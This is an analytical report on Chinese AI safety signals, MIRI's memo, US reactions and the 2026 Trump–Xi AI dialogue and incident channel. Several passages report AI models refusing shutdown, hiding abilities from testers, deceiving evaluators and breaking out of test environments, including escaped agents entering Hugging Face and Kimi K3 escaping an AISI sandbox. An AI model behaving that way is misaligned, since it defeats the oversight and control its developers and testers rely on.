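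### MIRI's memo, sorted by rank

MIRI has published three versions of *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*, with 11 items in April 2026, 12 in July and 13 in October. MIRI states openly that the memo combines statements by the government with statements by "prominent figures", but it doesn't rank them. Sorted by who was speaking, the October version looks like this:

| Speaker | Items | Number |
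|---|---|---|
| Top leaders | Xi in Shanghai; Xi with Biden on nuclear weapons; Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang at Davos; Premier Li Qiang in Shanghai | 4 |
| Ministries and diplomats | Global AI Governance Initiative; Zhang Jun at the Security Council; the Bletchley Declaration, which China signed | 3 |
| Standards committee | TC260's Framework 3.0 | 1 |
| CnAISDA | Its statement on AI governance, with warnings from its scientists | 1 |
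| Individual scholars | Zeng at the Security Council; Zeng's open letters and interview; Zeng and Xue with Senator Sanders; Xiao Qian | 4 |

Seven of the 13 items are therefore authoritative, five are not, and TC260's falls in between. That is a respectable proportion for a document written to persuade, but the two groups support different claims. All five items from CnAISDA and the scholars mention existential or catastrophic risk, human extinction or a danger to human survival, while none of the seven authoritative quotations does. Leaders and diplomats talk about global rules, fair cooperation and human control. The memo's evidence of a Chinese fear of extinction therefore comes entirely from scholars.

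MIRI improved the memo as it revised it. In July it dropped The Economist's article, which made an inference about Xi, and quoted Xi's speech instead. It introduced the quotation by saying that Xi had "warned that AI could escape human control". In October MIRI shortened this to "warned", which is safer because Xi had asked for measures against loss of control without describing how it might happen.

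The memo's quotation omits the point that follows the passage on human control. In the official English text of the speech, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, Xi (2026) goes on to call for opposition to "overstretching the national security concept in the field of AI", presumably a complaint about American technology restrictions. An American negotiator who had read only the memo could be surprised to hear the Chinese side raise both points.

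A list of promising signals also leaves out the people who disagree. The Jamestown Foundation, an American research group, describes a "cohort of accelerationist advisors" in China who present AI as a cure for the country's economic problems. An equally accurate memo could list 13 items from these advisors and their allies in government.

But MIRI missed some of the strongest official wording. It quoted the preface of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) on whether AI's development might exceed human control. It didn't quote the next page, where TC260 calls for prompt measures against risks to 人类生存发展 ("human survival and development") and for research into common norms on 灾难性风险 ("catastrophic risks"). These phrases are much closer to the scientists' vocabulary than anything MIRI quotes from a minister.

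### The readers who saw propaganda

On the evening of 29 April 2026, Bernie Sanders held a public discussion on Capitol Hill about the existential risks of AI. Zeng and Xue apparently joined from China, since Sanders thanked them for being up at seven in the morning. Sanders asked whether Yao was exaggerating when he spoke of existential risks. Zeng agreed with the concern and said that he and Xue had backed a statement calling for a halt to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Xue called the international response "not enough and not very effective", according to the transcript in Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*.

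Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent objected that Sanders was "inviting foreign nationals to tell the United States how to regulate AI". In another post he wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other nation set the global standard. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, told Fox News that he respected Sanders's concerns but found them overstated. He thought Americans should discuss child safety and lost jobs, but not in partnership with "foreign adversaries like the Chinese Communist Party". Stoll's *Bernie Sanders Partners With China In Anti-AI Crusade* opened with a claim that China was "desperate to use the left" to set America back.

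The Washington Free Beacon's *Chinese Propaganda Outlets Jump Into Crusade Against Data Centers* had the best argument, because it compared China's warnings with its spending. While Americans were hearing Chinese warnings about AI, it reported, China was offering technology companies subsidies that covered up to half of their data centres' energy costs. A professor loses nothing by calling for caution in Washington, and a country trying to catch up gains if its rival slows down.

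Sanders replied that if Trump could sit down with Xi, scientists from the two countries could do the same, according to Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026). Bessent also did not oppose talking to China about AI. About a week later, Geopolitechs reported, journalists asked the Chinese foreign ministry about a report that he would lead the American side in official talks on AI.

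Some of these critics read too much into the scholars, just as the most hopeful readers did. Sobolik treated a conversation with two academics as a partnership with the Party, and Fox News called them "officials" linked to the science ministry. Xue and Zeng had worked together on a ministry committee, but only as advisers. If they spoke for Beijing, their call to halt superintelligence would be Chinese policy, but nobody has found an official text that adopts it.

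Chinese officials also put these warnings in documents written for Chinese developers, which is evidence against the theory that they are propaganda for Americans. The science ministry's committee included human control in its norms in 2021, before ChatGPT existed and when few people in Washington would have noticed. Framework 3.0, which is in Chinese with an English version after it, has a box on AI models that refused to shut down, hid their abilities from testers or broke out of a test environment and into real systems. TC260 would have had little reason to give Chinese companies such detail if it regarded the whole subject as a trick on foreigners.

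A weaker version of the theory remains plausible. Xue's own institute, Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, publicised the panel in English as a joint warning, under the title *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026). Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group argued in the DigiChina forum that as Chinese models approach the frontier, the country's leaders have more reason to show foreign audiences that they have the same concerns. She left open whether the change was "strategic or opportunistic". Chinese commentators are just as suspicious of American warnings. When Anthropic called for slower AI development in September 2026, Global Times attacked the idea as a "Cold War" tactic, according to a headline in The Straits Times.

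### Which warnings became official language

The official texts contain most of the scientists' worries, but few of their demands:

| Warning or demand | Closest official wording | Time between them | Practical measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI must stay under human control (expert committee, September 2021) | Xi's initiative, October 2023 | Two years | Guidelines of May 2026: users keep the final say over an AI agent's decisions |
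| AI could improve itself explosively (Gao, 2021) | Framework 2.0, on a sudden "leap" in intelligence, September 2025 | About four years | None known |
| AI could endanger human survival (Zeng, July 2023) | Framework 3.0, September 2026, if not earlier | Three years at most | None known beyond a call for research on norms |
| Advanced models will deceive people (Yao, June 2025) | Framework 3.0, on models that deceive their testers | 15 months | An industry ministry institute's benchmark has covered deception since February 2026 |
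| Companies should spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety (Yao and Xue, October 2023) | None known | | None known |
| Stop the development of superintelligence (Zeng and Xue) | None known | | None known |

The intervals don't prove that officials took the ideas from these scholars. Foreign scientists were making the same arguments, and China had signed the Bletchley Declaration on advanced AI in November 2023. TC260 cites industry reports of actual deception by models. The break-ins it describes resemble a July 2026 incident in which escaped OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, an American model repository. Such incidents may have persuaded the committee more than Yao's lectures did.

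The sequence suggests that new wording is likely to appear first in TC260's documents. TC260 adopted "preventing loss of control" as a principle in September 2025, ten months before Xi used similar words in Shanghai. Framework 3.0 later repeated Xi's list of laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response almost word for word, so an analyst in September 2026 could not have counted the speech and the framework as independent evidence.

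A phrase can also change meaning between an expert proposal and a leader's speech. In July 2024 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and a group of policy advisers proposed treating AI safety research as a global public good that governments should pay for and share. The following April, Xi told the Politburo that AI itself could be a global public good. Scott Singer, in Webster and Loke's forum on that session, recognised the language of international safety scientists and took it as evidence that China was engaging with their ideas. Kristy Loke connected the phrase with China's promises of help to developing countries. Xi's later speech in Shanghai supports Loke's reading, since the "international public goods" he described there were mainly programmes to spread AI. The new offers that followed included 5,000 training places and a weather warning system for 30 countries.

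Practical rules are most developed for AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. The guidelines that the Cyberspace Administration and other agencies issued in May 2026 name "operational loss of control" as a security risk, alongside poisoned data and software flaws. They tell developers to improve how they detect, block and recover from an agent's improper behaviour. Companies can act on that now, whereas they could do little about a warning of extinction. But the guidelines apply as much to an agent that deletes the wrong files, which is far more common, as to one that seeks power.

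Other documents from the same period are softer. In May TC260 also released guidelines on the ethics and safety of AI applications, which the World Internet Conference (2026) described as a "principle-based and reference technical document". In July Lu summarized China's approach as concentrating on the safety of applications and imposing only "modest requirements" on the large models underneath them. That fits the account of a participant in several track II talks, who wrote on Geopolitechs in May that Chinese policymakers and companies there were still mostly concerned with chip restrictions, registering models, content rules and copyright, while the Americans wanted to discuss catastrophic risks.

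### When a list of risks is only a convention

Some Chinese writing about AI risk means less than it seems to, because the genre requires a discussion of dangers. Rogier Creemers of Leiden University made this point in *Chinese Assessments of AI* (Arcesati and Creemers) about four translated documents: a journal article by two academics, a white paper from an industry ministry institute, a vice minister's remarks and the readout of a State Council meeting. He called their approach "a very common mode of engagement with new technologies" among experts close to the state. These experts explain what the technology can do, set out its likely benefits and dangers, and recommend how the authorities should guide its use.

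An author in this genre would include a section on dangers whether or not officials were nervous. By the odds formula, the section should therefore hardly change anyone's estimate, though a reader who knows only one of these texts may conclude from it that Beijing is getting nervous. The choice of dangers is more useful evidence. The academics Huang Rihan and Yao Haolong worried about foreign manipulation of public opinion, leaks of government data, crime, mass unemployment and American dominance. Creemers's account of their article does not mention AI escaping human control.

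He still thought such documents gave some idea of the policies to expect, and he concluded from them that managing risk was a top priority where the Party's own position was at stake, as with undesirable content. So they can show which problems officials already recognise, but they are a poor measure of how much the leadership fears any of them.

The scientists' starkest warnings don't fit the pattern, because they don't end with advice on guiding the technology's use. Zeng wants work on superintelligence to stop, and Yao and Xue signed a paper that would cost every major AI company a third of its research budget. A conventional white paper would never contain such personal commitments, which are good evidence of what the three men think and of what Chinese academics are allowed to say in public. Xue's answer to Sanders about China's own rules was much closer to the pattern. He described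 a government "trying to balance between innovation and safety", which acts quickly, revises its rules later and avoids heavy punishment unless there is a clear danger to the public.

### Safety language and the priority of development

Official Chinese documents on AI usually list several goals without explaining which should give way when they conflict. In one sentence of Framework 3.0, TC260 calls for equal weight for development and security (发展和安全并重), then makes AI innovation and development the "first priority" (第一要务), and later asks for the research on catastrophic risks. MIRI could accurately quote the end of that sentence, and an accelerationist the middle.

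Xi's speech has a similar order. He first said that countries should seize a "rare, historic opportunity" and encourage open source and new applications, and then that AI should be secure and controllable. He compared AI to a fine horse that should gallop "with both speed and stability". The 2025 Politburo session is an even clearer case. The headline of the official report, in CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), is about self-reliance, practical applications and orderly development, but analysts concentrated on the report's paragraph about risk. The text was mainly about catching up, though Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China was right that it contained some of the most specific safety language in any high-level document up to then.

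Many officials would deny that the two goals conflict. Sheehan reports that Chinese scholars and policy advisers often repeat an old Party saying, "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security." On that view, slowing down would itself be dangerous, because China would depend on or be exposed to more advanced American systems. The minister of state security, Chen Yixin, gave an example of such exposure in an article on 13 September 2026, warning that American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could seriously threaten China's critical infrastructure. He was calling for stronger AI security because of what foreign models could do to China, so a reader who took his article as a warning about "loss of control" would have misunderstood him.

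Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, find that Chinese policy has swung between control and growth since 2017, depending on how the country sees its technological position and its economy. Lu's explanation for the change of tone in 2026 fits this pattern. She thinks Beijing treated the safety of large models as a distant concern while Chinese models lagged. If she is right, the same leaders could talk less about loss of control after a bad year for the economy or for Chinese AI, even if their view of the risk had not changed.

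A rule that burdens a Chinese company, such as a required test that delays a release, would be better evidence of priority. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China expected Xi's speech to lead to more testing before release and stricter limits on what companies may publish. She also noted that he had reaffirmed his support for open source despite safety concerns. The Chinese company Moonshot announced its powerful Kimi K3 model during the same conference. In August the model got past the controls of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute.

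## The 2026 Trump–Xi summits: what scholars proposed and what Beijing agreed

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. Several Chinese scholars published proposals for AI cooperation around the first meeting, and Xiao Qian published further proposals three weeks before the second. Both governments then issued dated texts, so readers can check which proposals Beijing accepted. It is much harder to show that the scholars influenced the result.

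### Four days in May

On 13 May, the day Trump arrived in Beijing, the think tank CICIR published an essay on how China and the United States could coexist. The essay named AI as an area that needed "constructive strategic stability", according to Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. It warned that losing control of AI could cause nuclear, biological, financial and social problems, and argued that only these two countries had the resources to lead others towards effective rules.

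The next afternoon, in the Great Hall of the People, Xi proposed "a constructive China–U.S. relationship of strategic stability". Wenxiang He (2026) writes in *Watching the Watchers* that within twelve hours the formula had appeared in a foreign ministry briefing and in commentaries by Xinhua, state television and *People's Daily*. By his account, Wang Yi explained on the morning of 15 May what it meant in practice, including keeping competition within "proper limits".

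University scholars then presented the formula to different audiences. Wu Xinbo of Fudan told American television viewers that the two countries now "look at each other even". Jin Canrong claimed on the Chinese website Guancha that China had won equality through its strength. Shen Yi, also of Fudan, traced the formula through official slogans of 1997 and 2013. Diao Daming of Renmin University said it built on the "general stability" of the months since the two presidents met in Busan in 2025. By the end of the week, Chinese scholars had published more than 40 commentaries.

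Wenxiang He does not see this as a market in which experts compete. He describes an institution with four roles:

- Production: Xi, the foreign ministry and the main state media release the formula.
- Diagnosis: CICIR and other security institutes describe the international situation that calls for it.
- Elaboration: university and think-tank scholars give it a history and work out its details.
- Translation: well-known commentators adapt it for Chinese or foreign audiences.

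The scholars disagreed about how long the stalemate would last, which economic tools China should use, how much Trump had changed, what American signals about Taiwan meant, and whether China should press its advantage or wait. But no senior figure questioned that the United States was a structural rival or that China should want strategic stability. Wenxiang He sees this as an example of guided autonomy, and it fits Wu Guoguang's term well.

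### Five questions and their limits

From this case Wenxiang He draws five questions for foreign readers:

1. When did the article appear in relation to the official formula?
2. Are people who do not normally coordinate using the same technical phrase?
3. Which of the four roles is the author playing in this particular outlet?
4. What are scholars disputing, and what does nobody dispute?
5. To which subjects are specialists attaching the new formula, and do they stand to gain from it?

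The fifth question matters most for AI. A specialist who persuades officials that "strategic stability" covers AI governance can expect more funding, attention and invitations to unofficial talks. Wenxiang He thinks the subjects such specialists promote are likely to reach the official agenda next, though he calls this only an indication. He also admits that a scholar promoting a subject and a scholar carrying out an instruction leave "nearly identical fingerprints".

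The example of Fudan's AI governance centre shows how little the fifth question may add. On 25 May Fudan University published a commentary saying that the new vision of strategic stability had helped bring AI into a more pragmatic framework for dialogue. Ten days earlier, the presidents had agreed to hold government talks on AI, so the commentary could not have forecast that agreement.

The essay's evidence has other weaknesses. The *People's Daily* commentary was scheduled for the front page of 16 May, so it could have appeared within twelve hours of Xi's remarks only if the newspaper released it online well in advance. More importantly, the formula was the main news from the summit, so scholars whom journalists asked about the meeting would have repeated it even without coordination. Wenxiang He also doesn't compare May with an earlier summit, which could show whether this wave was unusual.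 He concedes that the timing "does not prove a single command chain".

He is also a junior member of the community he describes. According to a biographical note, he has worked for several Shanghai institutes and for CISS Youth, and is about to start graduate study at Fudan. This experience helps him understand how such institutes work, but may also lead him to see more order in them than there is.

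The CICIR essay is the strongest part of his case because it used the phrase "constructive strategic stability" on 13 May, a day before Xi did. CICIR could have arrived at the phrase independently, but the timing makes that unlikely, and advance knowledge is the simplest explanation. The White House adopted the phrase too, so diplomats on both sides had presumably agreed on it before Trump landed, and a well-connected institute could have learned of it from them. The essay would have given readers about a day's notice.

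### The September explanation, almost word for word

Xi's visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September produced a clearer case of scholars following officials. The two presidents extended the formula to describe a relationship "based on respect, fairness and reciprocity". On 26 September Wang Yi defined each of the three words for reporters, according to the state broadcaster. He said fairness meant settling differences through consultation, avoiding zero-sum games and not seeking absolute advantage for one side.

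Three days later Xinhua published an interview with three scholars, including Da Wei, the director of CISS. His definitions of fairness and reciprocity match Wang's almost word for word. Another of the three, Yuan Zheng of CASS, repeated whole sentences about managing disagreements from Wang's briefing. Xinhua's editors may have supplied some of this wording. Either way, a reader who had Wang's briefing would have learned nothing more about Beijing's position from these passages.

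The scholars' explanations could also mislead a reader about where the words came from. Diao Daming said on state radio that the extended formula rested on principles China had always followed. But the White House had used two of the three words in May, when, as Liu notes in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, its account described a relationship based on "fairness and reciprocity". It then put both ideas in the title of its September fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). China apparently accepted an American phrase, added "respect" to the front and had scholars explain the result as Chinese tradition.

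Da Wei and Xiao Qian are director and deputy director of the same centre, and Da's interview and Xiao's *Foreign Policy* article appeared within four weeks of each other. The two texts differ greatly when judged by Wenxiang He's questions. The interview came days after the official "strategic stability" formula and copied its explanation. Xiao's article came before the summit and did not use the formula, although she quoted Xi's July speech on AI. A foreign official could have learned something that was not already in an official text only from Xiao's article.

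### What the scholars proposed on AI

Xiao had set out her main ideas on 12 May. According to Concordia AI's newsletter, she called a sweeping framework for cooperation "unrealistic" and suggested narrower steps: exchanges on how to evaluate AI safety, joint or parallel scenario exercises, talks on terminology, and communication mechanisms for AI incidents. One reason she gave was that a government might mistake an AI malfunction for a deliberate attack.

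Cai Cuihong of Fudan published her proposals two days later and organised them around principles. The first was reciprocity. China could exchange safety incident reports and methods of testing models, but would not accept "being folded passively" into review systems that Washington had designed alone. The second was limited scope. She wanted the governments to focus on high-risk subjects such as cyberattacks, fraud, loss of control and critical infrastructure, and warned them not to use AI security to justify restricting open-source models or scientific exchange. The third was openness to developing countries.

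Much of the material in the report that CISS dated June 2026 is older than that date. Xiao's chapter refers to Trump's "upcoming visit", so she wrote it before the May summit. It repeats her call for communication on major incidents and for discussions of testing. Sun Chenghao's chapter includes his nuclear proposals and also suggests cooperation on cross-border risks, on jobs and on using AI for disaster forecasting and public health. An analyst who counted the May articles and the June report separately would have counted some ideas twice.

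Xiao added more detail on 3 September. Besides the contact points, she proposed:

- a joint technical working group that would meet regularly
- lists of critical infrastructure to protect from AI-enabled cyberattacks, and voluntary lists of unacceptable attacks
- technical standards that would let each country recognise the other's watermarks on AI-generated content
- cooperation on protecting children and helping workers adapt
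- safe meeting places for scientists, possibly in third countries

She also asked governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a round of talks. Some of these ideas would benefit institutes like hers, which organise the kind of meeting she wanted to protect. They may still be good ideas, but she had a reason to propose them whatever Beijing was planning.

### From a trade meeting to two summit texts

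Journalists broke the news of the government talks. On 21 July Reuters reported that the two countries would discuss AI in September, before Xi's visit (cited in Washington Examiner, *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*, 2026). A week later Asia Times reported that, according to Chinese state media and commentators, Washington had asked for the talks because it feared losing its lead.

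The talks took place on 20 September at JPMorgan's New York headquarters, during the eighth round of trade consultations. Caixin named three members of the Chinese team: Vice-Premier He Lifeng, the trade negotiator Li Chenggang and Liao Min, a vice minister of finance. None of them is an AI specialist. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the American trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment were not part of the AI discussion. The Americans had therefore brought AI into the trade talks but excluded export controls, the AI trade issue that Beijing most wanted to reopen.

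Six days later both governments announced the dialogue and the incident channel. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) covers the substance in two sentences. The White House said the two sides had also agreed to refer to AI as "super intelligence", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China's text does not contain the term, and Xi still said "AI" in November, at least in the Chinese account. If the two sides did agree on the term, Beijing has not used it in its own announcements.

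Bessent gave more detail in a speech to the National Committee on US–China Relations in New York on 10 November. Besides the exchanges on testing, he expected the two sides to discuss "keeping human judgment firmly in command", and he said they had agreed on a direct channel for reporting serious incidents, according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In 2025, delegates to the committee's track II dialogue had recommended talks on testing, so Bessent's audience would have recognised the idea, but American officials could have got it from many other sources.

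### What came out of Shenzhen

The Shenzhen meeting of 19 November added little that Beijing has confirmed. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) has one sentence on AI, in which Xi repeated his usual call for human control and also asked for more communication and coordination on safety risks. The two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for their relationship, but Xinhua did not connect the plan with AI. Its report contains nothing about the incident channel or testing.

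Bessent described a broader agreement the day after the meeting, telling the American broadcaster CNBC that the presidents had agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) carries the Reuters report of the interview. Such an agreement would go well beyond the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons because it would also cover conventional forces. But Xi's reported sentence is about AI in general and does not mention the armed forces. Until a Chinese text confirms the agreement, analysts can attribute it only to Bessent.

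| Subject | Chinese accounts | American accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the dialogue | Exchange views on "AI-related risks and benefits" | Discuss "risks and benefits related to SI" |
| Name for the technology | AI | "Super intelligence", which both sides supposedly agreed to use |
| Incident channel | Agreed in September; not in the report on Shenzhen | Agreed in September; Bessent described it again on 10 November |
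| Testing models before release | Nothing in the September or November summit texts | Bessent expected the two sides to exchange practices |
| Human control | AI should always remain under human control | Humans must take part in major military decisions |

BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) made a less reliable claim, that the two presidents had agreed on "minimum guardrails". Neither Xinhua's report nor Reuters' account of Bessent's interview contains that phrase. On the same day, Trump said the United States opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). He may have accepted some bilateral safeguards while rejecting global ones, but the headline alone is not enough to establish that.

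China announced that the next round of the AI dialogue would take place in November. As of early December, neither government is known to have said that it took place.

### Scoring the proposals

In the table below, a proposal counts as adopted if both governments announced it, and as partly adopted if only one did or if the official wording is much vaguer than the proposal. It counts as contradicted if either government did something that conflicts with it.

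| Proposal | Proposed by | Official result by early December 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication mechanism for AI incidents | Xiao, Cai | Both governments agreed to a channel | Adopted |
| Exchanges on testing and evaluation | Xiao, Cai | Expected by Bessent; not in the Chinese summit texts | Partly adopted |
| Joint action against misuse by criminals and terrorists | Xiao, Sun | Xi spoke of preventing misuse together; no known measures | Partly adopted |
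| Reciprocity | Cai | In the September formula for the whole relationship | Partly adopted |
| Emergency contact points in the relevant agencies | Xiao | No agencies named in public | Absent |
| Regular technical working group | Xiao | None announced | Absent |
| Joint or parallel scenario exercises | Xiao | None announced | Absent |
| Talks on terminology and types of risk | Xiao | None announced | Absent |
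| Cooperation on jobs and the social effects of AI | Xiao, Sun | Nothing specific in the summit texts on AI | Absent |
| A role for developing countries | Cai | Not in the bilateral texts on AI | Absent |
| Limit the talks to a few high-risk subjects | Cai | The dialogue covers risks and benefits in general | Contradicted |
| No new technology restrictions just before talks | Xiao | Washington tightened its chip rules three days before Shenzhen | Contradicted |

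One of the 12 proposals was adopted and three were partly adopted. This is a fair result for scholars who hold no office, but some of the scores are generous. Xi's remark about misuse, which Xinhua reported after his September visit, repeated a point from his July speech in Shanghai. Bessent had also said in May that the talks would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. "Reciprocity" was already in the White House's account of the May summit, so its appearance in the September formula isn't evidence that anyone in Beijing took it from Cai.

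The two contradictions also need careful interpretation. Xiao was asking Washington to hold back its technology restrictions, and Washington didn't. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that chips and export controls were still in dispute when the presidents met. This result shows what the Americans were willing to do, and Beijing's view of such restrictions was never in doubt. The announced subject of the dialogue is broad, but officials could still choose the kind of short agenda Cai wanted.

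A long list of proposals also makes at least one success likely. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the 12 had a 10% chance of becoming policy for reasons unrelated to the scholars. If the chances were independent, the probability of at least one match would be 1 − 0.9¹², or about 72%. An analyst who remembered only the incident channel could easily credit Xiao with foresight or inside information, even though the match could have happened without either.

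This calculation gives Xiao's proposals equal weight, although she emphasized some more than others. She called for communication about incidents and discussions of testing in all three texts (May, the CISS report and September), and these were the two practical measures that did best. Her emphasis was therefore a better guide than her full list, but she may have repeated these ideas because they were already familiar to specialists in both countries.

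### Did the scholars foresee the trade channel?

No Chinese scholar is known to have predicted that trade officials would conduct the AI talks. Xiao's chapter in the CISS report treats trade as competing with AI safety for the presidents' attention. She observed that most discussion of Trump's visit concerned "tariffs, trade, and semiconductors" and asked the presidents to make time for AI safety too. She also did not say in September which agencies her proposed contact points would connect.

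American personnel were a better clue. In May Bessent, who already led the trade negotiations with He Lifeng, described the planned talks on "AI protocols" as one of the summit's three most important achievements. If Bessent was going to represent the United States, He Lifeng was the obvious counterpart by diplomatic custom. A senior American official later explained Bessent's role to Curi and Caputo (2026), in *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says*, by saying that he and Greer were "the point guys on China".

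Despite his high rank, Bessent was less reliable on timing, which depended on another government. He said in May that the talks could begin within four to eight weeks, but they began after about 18 weeks.

The scholars may have missed the trade channel because their contacts were outside it. CISS was founded by a former vice foreign minister, and its researchers mostly write about diplomacy and security. Even if they had known all the foreign ministry's plans, they might have known little about what a vice-premier responsible for trade intended. Beijing may also have decided late or followed Washington's choice of negotiator. In each case, a foreign government relying on these scholars would have prepared useful subjects for the talks but briefed the wrong officials.

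### Who thought of the incident channel

Many reports in September described the channel as a hotline, and some compared it to the Cold War "red telephone". *Bessent* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, cites Bessent on the record. He told reporters in New York on the evening of 20 September that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. Caixin, whose correspondent was also there, reported the proposal as American and added that it would go to the summit. This evidence is much firmer than the anonymous 2023 story about a pledge on autonomous weapons, because a cabinet member was describing his own government's proposal.

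On 21 September Stanciuc noted that Beijing had not said whether it would accept the American proposal. Beijing accepted within the week. The first explanation for the match with Xiao's article is therefore that Beijing was responding to Washington. Washington would probably have made its proposal even if Xiao had written nothing, and Beijing would have had to answer it.

The idea of an emergency channel was older than either text, however. Xi had reportedly seemed serious about one at Woodside in 2023, experts had discussed one in Munich in February 2026, and Xiao and Cai had both written about incident communication in May. By September, specialists and some officials in both countries shared the idea, and the published record does not show who had it first. Bessent's claim establishes only who proposed it in New York.

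Xiao could have known what was coming, since Reuters had reported the planned talks in July and her centre is in touch with officials. But her published articles give little reason to think she did. She had made the same suggestion four months earlier, before the presidents had agreed to any dialogue. She also complained that Beijing's silence was leaving the United States to shape many of the proposed agenda items, which proved a good description of how the channel came about. CICIR's use of Xi's formula on 13 May is far better evidence of advance knowledge, because the phrase was unusual and CICIR used it just one day before Xi did.

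Influence on Beijing is the hardest explanation to test. Chinese officials may have read arguments for such a channel in CISS's reports on its dialogue with Brookings long before Bessent proposed one, and that could have helped them accept it in six days. But American negotiators may equally have raised it privately during the summer, and Beijing gives up very little by agreeing to a channel with no published rules. Only Chinese working papers, or an official willing to describe them, could settle this.

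Xiao's article was more useful for judging whether Beijing would object. By the evening of 20 September it was clear that Washington wanted the channel, but Chinese officials had said nothing about it. Two scholars at leading state universities had publicly argued for something similar, one of them in an American magazine, and no Chinese official is known to have contradicted them. This made a flat refusal less likely, but it could not show whether Beijing would agree that week or on what terms.

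The terms remain largely unknown. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) said China's September statement gave few details, and Berkowitz found it unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that in mid-November officials had still not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. If Beijing eventually builds the channel up from the agency contact points that Xiao proposed, there will be stronger evidence that officials used her work.
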